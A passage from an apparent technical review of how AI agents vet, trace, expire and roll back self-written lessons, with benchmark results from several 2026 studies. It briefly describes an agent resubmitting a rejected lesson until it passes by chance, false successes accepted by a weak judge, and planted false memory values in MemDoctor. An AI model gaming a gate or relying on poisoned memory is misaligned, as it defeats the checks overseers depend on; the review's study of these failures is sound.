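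An agent may propose a bad lesson again after it has been rejected. If the lesson fails one time in ten, and the system tests it on 16 fresh probes each time, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing all 16 at least once in five attempts. The system should therefore keep a record of the lessons it has rejected.

Tang and colleagues prove that a stored lesson will, with high probability, meet all three limits on tasks drawn in the same way as the probes. However, the proof covers a stricter rule than the one they used, replacing the measured averages with confidence bounds that allow for the small number of probes. With only 8 probes for gain and 95 per cent confidence, that rule subtracts at least 2.4 from the measured gain. Since a gain can't exceed 1, the rule would reject every lesson. A gate could offer the guarantee with far more probes, but the theorem doesn't apply to the experiments.

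### Replaying one decision

Another test takes much less compute because it runs no new tasks. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Anchor, which checks whether a note would change the decision it came from. After a task, the model picks up to five important steps, writes a note about each, and labels the step as a success to repeat or a failure to correct. The system then puts the model back in the same situation, once with the note and once without, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the available actions. It doesn't carry out any of them.

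Let P be the probabilities without the note, P′ those with it, and A the average of the two. The size of the change is their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

M = ½ Σ P log₂(P/A) + ½ Σ P′ log₂(P′/A)

where the sums run over the actions. M is 0 if the note changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose there are two actions, and a note raises the probability of one from 50 to 80 per cent. Then M is about 0.07. That would be enough for a note about a success, which needs 0.05, but too little for a note about a failure, which needs 0.12.

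The change must also go in the right direction. A note about a success must make the original action more likely and leave it as the model's first choice, while a note about a failure must either make the original action less likely or lead the model to prefer another one.

Most of the 2,785 notes that Yin and colleagues examined in ALFWorld hardly changed the probabilities. Others had the opposite of their intended effect, making a failed action more likely or a successful one less likely. That fits the earlier finding that models became more likely to repeat a failed call once its text was in the transcript. The researchers then tested agents on held-out tasks with different gates, using the model Qwen3.5-27B:

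| Notes stored | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| Those with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3% |

Checking only the size of the effect added 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Checking the direction as well added 21.4 points, and the final memory held 41 per cent fewer notes than a memory that stored everything. The best competing memory system scored 92.5 per cent.

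This gate tests whether a note has the effect the model intended, but not whether the intention was right. The same model also decides which steps were successes, so if it labels a mistake as a success, the gate will admit notes that reinforce the mistake and reject those that would correct it. In ALFWorld, the system also compared only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so it couldn't distinguish a note that sends the agent to the right drawer from one that sends it to the wrong one. The large gain suggests that notes with no effect or the wrong effect are a bigger problem in ALFWorld than one might expect, but it doesn't mean the stored notes were all true.

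Anchor also needs a list of possible actions and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Deciding which successes count

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) screens the evidence behind a lesson rather than testing the lesson's effects. It divides a trajectory into subtasks, each with one objective. For each subtask, a model records whether it succeeded, what kind of evidence supports that verdict, and whether the credit belongs to a stored skill or to the agent's own exploration. Only successful subtasks that contain a reusable discovery can change the skill library. If several subtasks support the same change, the system combines them into one edit.

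This should stop a skill from getting credit for a success it didn't contribute to. But nobody reruns the subtask without the supposed cause, so the flaky upload could still produce a false lesson.

Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote with OpenAI's Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, making five attempts at each. As the agent learned from one task to the next, its scores compared as follows:

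| Model | No skills | SkillsVote | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 52.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 77.7% |

The gain with GPT-5.5 was about 4 attempts out of 445. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software issues, the gains were 1.2 to 2.7 points. All six comparisons favour SkillsVote, which is better evidence than any single one. However, GPT-5.2's score on the hardest tasks fell from 40.7 to 34.0 per cent with SkillsVote. A method that turned finished trajectories into skills without this screening did as well as SkillsVote overall with GPT-5.2, but lowered the scores of the other two models.

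### Accepting edits that improve held-out results

Another approach is to judge an edit by its results on tasks the model didn't use to write it. Li's survey of changing skill libraries describes two such designs. SkillOpt makes small additions, deletions and replacements in a skill document and accepts an edit only if the agent's score on held-out tasks improves. SkillGen judges a new skill by its net effect, which is the number of failures it repairs minus the number it causes.

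The two rules for harm can lead to different decisions. If a skill repairs eight failures and causes two, its net effect is positive, but FGSE would reject it or try to narrow it. Accepting the skill makes sense if all failures are equally serious, but less sense if the repaired failures are badly formatted reports and the new ones are deleted files.

Held-out scores can also improve by luck. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and an edit has no effect. If the agent attempts 50 tasks with the edit and 50 without, it will score higher with the edit about 46 per cent of the time. A gate that accepts any improvement would let through nearly half of such edits, so it needs a minimum gain, more tasks or several runs of each task. If the system uses the same held-out tasks for many edits, the skill may also overfit to them, which Li lists as a remaining weakness of such systems.

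Li lists the value of testing lessons before storing them among the survey's best-supported findings. The survey's clearest example is CoEvoSkills, a system whose pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1 to 41.1 per cent when its developers removed the component that checked new skills. Li adds that the evidence supports some testing over none but doesn't show that more testing is always better. The studies used different models, tasks and graders, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of how much testing helps.

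The results for FGSE, Anchor and SkillsVote each come from a single preprint by the team that built the system. None of the three papers tests another's gate, so there is no direct comparison between running a full set of probes and replaying one decision, which takes much less compute.

### Objections to gates

Testing a lesson can take more attempts than its benefit justifies. FGSE's default settings require up to 80 attempts for each lesson, 40 with it and 40 without, and the system may propose three lessons after a single task. Suppose a lesson raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent on the tasks where it applies. Without the lesson, 80 attempts at real tasks would produce about 40 successes, and the lesson must apply to about 400 tasks before it adds that many. Testing may be worthwhile for a company whose agents handle thousands of similar requests, but not for a person who wants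 help with a few unusual jobs.

Choosing the probes well reduces the amount of testing needed. With about eight probes, FGSE's selection found roughly twice as many bad lessons as random selection did. Anchor's replay examines a single decision only twice for each note. On WebShop, Anchor used about a third fewer tokens in total than ReasoningBank, including those used for the tests.

A test may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the lesson. A model that learns to order two pairs of shoes, without noticing that this worked because returns were free, is unlikely to invent a test case in which the shop charges for returns. In OPENSKILL, more than two fifths of the tasks that passed the model's own tests failed the real ones. A test helps most when its errors are unrelated to those in the lesson, which is the same condition that Asadolahi and colleagues set for checkers. FGSE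 partly meets this condition by taking some probes from real past tasks and scoring them with programs. When only a model's review is available, it may still be better than nothing, as it was for the skills that GPT-5.5 reviewed on WebShop.

Strict gates also reject useful lessons. In FGSE, any drop in score on a risky task counts as a failure, even if it happened by chance. Suppose the agent normally solves each of the 16 risky tasks 95 per cent of the time and attempts each once with the lesson and once without. A harmless lesson would then pass on all 16 only 46 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same random seeds in both conditions where the environment allows it. They also found that a more conservative gate stored few harmful lessons but produced much smaller gains. Lessons about rare tasks are especially likely to be lost, because the agent may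 not have eight similar tasks to test them on.

The most serious limitation is that many tasks have no checker. FGSE excludes any probe that a program can't score, so it can't test a lesson about how to word a difficult email or which of two customers a request refers to. Official checkers can also miss broken procedures, as in τ-bench, and a gate that relies on one will miss them too. According to Li, some systems admit a skill on trial in uncertain cases, then promote, demote or remove it as evidence from use accumulates.

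## Tracing, retracting and expiring stored lessons

Some mistaken lessons will pass any test a developer can practically run, and some sound ones will go out of date after the agent stores them. To correct such a lesson, someone has to find it and then work out what else it has affected. Both steps depend on provenance, the record of which episodes, verdicts and earlier lessons a stored lesson came from.

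### What the record should contain

| Field | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source episodes | Compare the lesson with what happened, and find every lesson drawn from an attempt that proves to be a false success |
| The verdict and who gave it (a grader, a judge model or the agent) | Recheck all lessons that rest on an unreliable judge |
| Versions of the model and tools | Find lessons that a software update may have made obsolete |
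| Earlier lessons in context | Find lessons that may have inherited a mistake |
| Later uses and their outcomes | See whether the lesson helps, and find work that needs correcting |

Suppose a company discovers that its judge model has been accepting forms that the agent never saved. If each lesson's record names the judge, a developer can list all the lessons based on its verdicts about forms. Otherwise, she would have to read the whole memory, where a lesson from an unsaved form looks like any other. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can debug bad guidance without a link to the trajectory and outcome it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, also recommends keeping the previous version of each entry, the reason for every update and a marker on entries that are no longer valid.

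*Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that the most common consolidation methods drop the sources when turning episodes into general statements, so the sources are missing when someone later disputes a statement.

### Withdrawing what depends on a mistake

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. A simple reason is a list of other beliefs, and it is valid as long as all of them hold. The program labels a belief "in" if it has at least one valid reason, and "out" if it has none. When a belief goes out, the program rechecks everything that depends on it. It keeps the belief in storage and labels it "in" again if one of its reasons becomes valid again.

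Suppose an agent submits invoices through a customer's website. In attempt 1 it submitted an invoice for €12,000 without an order number, and in attempt 2 it did the same with one for €800. It judged both attempts successful and stored three lessons:

| Lesson | Reasons | After attempt 1 proves a false success |
|---|---|---|
| A. The website accepts invoices without an order number. | Attempt 1, or attempt 2 | In |
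| B. It accepts them even above €10,000. | Attempt 1 | Out |
| C. Never ask colleagues for an order number. | A and B together | Out |

A week later, the customer rejects the larger invoice. Lesson A stays in because attempt 2 supports it independently. Lesson B has no other support, so it goes out, and so does C, which depends on B. If the agent had needed both attempts to arrive at A, for example by comparing them, A would have gone out too.

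The result depends on how fully the system recorded the reasons. If the agent judged both attempts by the message "Received", both verdicts assume that "Received" means "accepted". If each recorded reason includes that assumption, the program also withdraws A when the assumption fails. If the reasons include only the attempts, the program keeps A, even though the remaining evidence is no better than the evidence it just discarded.

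Removing a reason also doesn't produce a new lesson. The rejected invoice is evidence that large invoices need an order number, but a person or a model still has to write that lesson.

Doyle's system doesn't let a belief support itself through circular reasoning. Agents need the same rule, because a stored lesson can lead to the attempts that later seem to confirm it, as with the monthly queries that kept counting cancelled orders.

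### Why free text hides what it depends on

In a truth maintenance system, the program that derives a belief also supplies the reason for it. When a language model reads eight attempts and some older lessons and then writes one sentence of advice, it doesn't reliably record which of them influenced the advice. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that citing a source can identify related evidence without showing how a summary depends on that evidence.

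If a developer treated everything in the model's context as a reason for the new lesson, the system would withdraw too many lessons when one of those reasons proved false. If one attempt in ten is a false success and each lesson lists eight independent attempts, 57 per cent of lessons list at least one false success, and many of those lessons would be sound. Asking a model to pick out the real dependencies is more selective, but the model can be wrong. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agent memory, relies on a language model to infer, within fixed rules, how new evidence bears on old entries.

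A system could also rewrite each affected lesson from the remaining attempts, much as software build systems rebuild a program when a source file changes. *MemShift* (2026) points out that this works well for build systems because rebuilding is deterministic, so the same files always produce the same program. A language model may write a different lesson each time, with new mistakes. To reduce the work, a system could mark the affected lessons as doubtful and recheck each one only when the agent next needs it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) cites software that updates its results this way as a model for agent memory.

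### Lessons with links to their sources

A lesson's source is clearest when the lesson comes from a single attempt. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a memory called WikiTrace, which draws each lesson from one attempt and links it to a short account of why that attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent reads all the lessons before a task. It is prompted to open the sources if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails.

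In one of their examples, ExpeL had stored the rule that an ALFWorld lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The attempt that the rule came from contradicted it, but an agent that saw only the rule followed it and failed a task it could solve without memory.

Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with a version that had the same lessons but no sources and no instruction to check them. They used eight test sets, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld.

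| | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Failures on tasks the agent usually solves without memory | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The 9.7 per cent comes from running the agent again without memory, so it measures how often such tasks fail by chance. WikiTrace scored higher than the version without sources on all eight sets. A judge model also examined failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It attributed 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons in the version without sources, and 13 in WikiTrace.

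Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to the sources, but the instruction to check them may have helped by itself. WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent opened no source. Its lead was 1.6 to 4.7 points larger in runs where the agent did open one. But the agent chose when to do so, and in the three text-based environments it opened a source in 22 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 44 per cent on hard ones.

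WikiTrace never changes or deletes a lesson. If an agent discovers that one is wrong, the correction helps only with the current task, and the next agent has to discover the mistake again. WikiTrace also writes each lesson from a single attempt, so it doesn't compare attempts, although doing so produced better lessons in Hippo.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

*MemDoctor* works back from a wrong answer to its cause. It studies an assistant's memory of conversations and images, not lessons about how to act. The assistant writes a record of each turn in a conversation, merges it with related records, retrieves records for a question and then answers. The researchers corrected one stage at a time and traced 394 of 467 wrong answers to the stage where the error began. In 62 per cent of the traced cases, the error began before the answering stage, more often in retrieval than in writing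 or merging.

The researchers also planted false values in memory. This raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 points, and the false values were still there at the end in 80 per cent of cases. Of the wrong answers, 97 per cent cited the altered record as evidence. The increase was 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but only 10 points when something did. This is a good reason to keep original records alongside anything written from them.

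The model that built the memory traces an error backwards. It first looks for the facts it needs in the records it read, then lower down in the search results, then in earlier versions of a record. If it finds them in none of these, it concludes that the error arose when the record was written. The system accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory.

The model had up to five rounds and was told whether its answer was right. It identified the faulty stage in 67 per cent of 247 planted failures and recovered the right answer in 62 per cent. About half of these failures appear to have been retrieval misses, in which the stored records were intact. False values were harder to diagnose, and the model found no fault in two thirds of those cases when it wasn't told that its answer was wrong. When told, it mostly attributed the error to its own use of the evidence, because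 the false record seemed to support the answer.

An assistant in ordinary use rarely learns whether its answers are right. In a test without that feedback, a smaller model corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers discarded each repair before the next question, so they didn't test whether repairs last.

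Lessons about how to act would probably be harder to repair than stored facts. If a record gives the wrong date for a meeting, the original conversation contains the right one. A trajectory shows what the agent did, but often not why the attempt failed, so a model that rereads it may give the same wrong explanation again.

### Removing lessons by rule

A system can also expire lessons, which means removing or demoting them without investigating them. An age rule expires a lesson a fixed time after the agent stored it, a disuse rule does so once the system has stopped retrieving it, and a failure rule does so if the agent does badly on the tasks for which it retrieves the lesson.

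| Rule | Sound lessons it may remove | Mistakes it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Rarely needed ones | Recent ones |
| Disuse | Rarely needed ones | Frequently used ones |
| Later failures | Those for hard tasks | Those the judge overlooks, or that the agent never uses |

Some formulas described as ageing really measure disuse. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a Weibull decay function, whose usual form gives a memory the weight

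w = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the system last retrieved the memory, η sets how long memories last, and κ sets whether the weight falls mainly early or late. With η at 90 days and κ at 1, a correct lesson about the annual accounts would fall to 1.7 per cent of its full weight after a year without use. A wrong rule that the system retrieves every day would never fall below 98.9 per cent, because frequent use protects it, as it protected errors under the skill score that favoured long records.

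The evidence on such formulas is mixed. According to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), tests with A-Mem suggest that forgetting curves keep memory small and searches fast but substantially reduce task performance. *FadeMem* (2026) reports better retrieval from long conversations with 45 per cent less storage. But its system also merges related memories and resolves conflicts between them, so these gains may not come from forgetting.

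### What happened when the judge was weak

Xiong and colleagues ran the clearest test of expiry, trying two deletion rules on their three agents. Every 200 or 300 tasks, the disuse rule deleted records retrieved no more than once in that period. For EHRAgent, it deleted only those not retrieved at all. The failure rule deleted a record after at least five retrievals if the agent's average result on those tasks was poor. They also tested the two rules together. Their formula for the combination requires both conditions, but the memories ended up smaller than under either rule alone, so in the experiments they must have deleted records that met either condition.

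The same evaluator decided what to store, using either the true answers or a language model's assessment, and judged how well later tasks went.

| Evaluator | Agent | No deletion | Disuse | Later failures | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | EHRAgent | 38.9% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| True answers | AgentDriver | 50.9% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| True answers | Network attacks | 63.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
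| Model's opinion | EHRAgent | 31.4% | 30.3% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| Model's opinion | AgentDriver | 37.0% | 36.4% | 34.0% | 35.6% |
| Model's opinion | Network attacks | 60.7% | 59.6% | 53.1% | 53.8% |

The disuse rule shrank memories by 60 to 85 per cent and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points, so most records evidently did little good. But an average over thousands of similar tasks gives little weight to rare ones, so the result doesn't show that unused lessons are safe to delete.

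The failure rule improved all three agents, though AgentDriver only slightly, even when every new record had already passed a comparison with the true answer before storage. The records it deleted had resembled later tasks without leading to similar outputs, so they were poor examples for those tasks even if they were correct for their own. Later use therefore gave information that the comparison had missed. In the published version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues call the evaluations of later tasks "free quality labels" for stored memories.

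Those labels are only as accurate as the evaluator. When the evaluator was a language model, the failure rule lowered the score of two agents, and the network agent lost 7.6 points. That agent also finished with more records than it did without deletion (1,115 versus 1,083). Since the rule can only remove records, the evaluator must have accepted more new attempts while fewer of them were correct. Perhaps the deletions left mainly records that produced convincing answers, and the agent copied them.

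The researchers also grouped tasks by type and presented one type at a time. EHRAgent then did worse with the failure rule alone than with the combined rule, probably because records from earlier types were no longer useful but were retrieved too rarely to collect five results, so only the disuse rule could remove them.

Even when based on true outcomes, a failure count can mislead if it ignores task difficulty. Suppose a system deletes a lesson if the agent succeeds in at most two of the first five tasks for which it retrieves the lesson. A lesson that raises success on a hard task from 20 to 40 per cent would have a 68 per cent chance of deletion, while one that lowers success on an easy task from 95 to 80 per cent would have a 6 per cent chance. To judge a lesson's effect, the system would have to compare results with and without it, for example by rerunning probes like those that Tang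 and colleagues use before storage.

### Versions and rollback

If an edit has turned a good lesson into a bad one, deleting the entry won't restore the good one. A system that keeps old versions can instead roll back, which means restoring an earlier version of an entry or of the whole memory. Ways of recovering from a bad entry appear less often than provenance in the papers that *Always-On Agents* covers.

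Rolling back an edit can also show whether it helped. *EASE* (2026), which presents a method for maintaining skill libraries, tested agents with an edited library and with the same library after one edit was undone. On ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, the average benefit of an edit was 52 to 60 per cent larger than with SkillOS, a competing method, and the libraries were 35 to 41 per cent smaller. These comparisons cover selected edits, so, as the paper acknowledges, they don't show that every skill in the library helps.

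*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested automatic rollback on robot skills that were trained modules rather than text. The rule restored a skill's previous version if performance in use fell more than 15 per cent below its recent median. The researchers planted 12 faulty versions. When no gate blocked them, they reduced the robot's reward by 14.5 per cent on average, and in 11 cases performance recovered after about one more round of training. The average loss was slightly below the level that triggers the rule, so rollback may have had little to do with the recovery. The researchers also warn that if the robot was already failing every time, a fault can clearly lower the reward without changing the success rate. A rule that counts failures would miss it.

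Restoring an old version of the whole memory also discards every good lesson the agent has stored since, and the mistake can still return if the system keeps the attempts made with the bad lesson. Rollback can't undo what the agent has already done. After restoring the memory of the agent that submits invoices, someone would still have to search the record of the lesson's later uses to find the invoices the agent sent without order numbers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before an update goes into use and controlling them more strictly.
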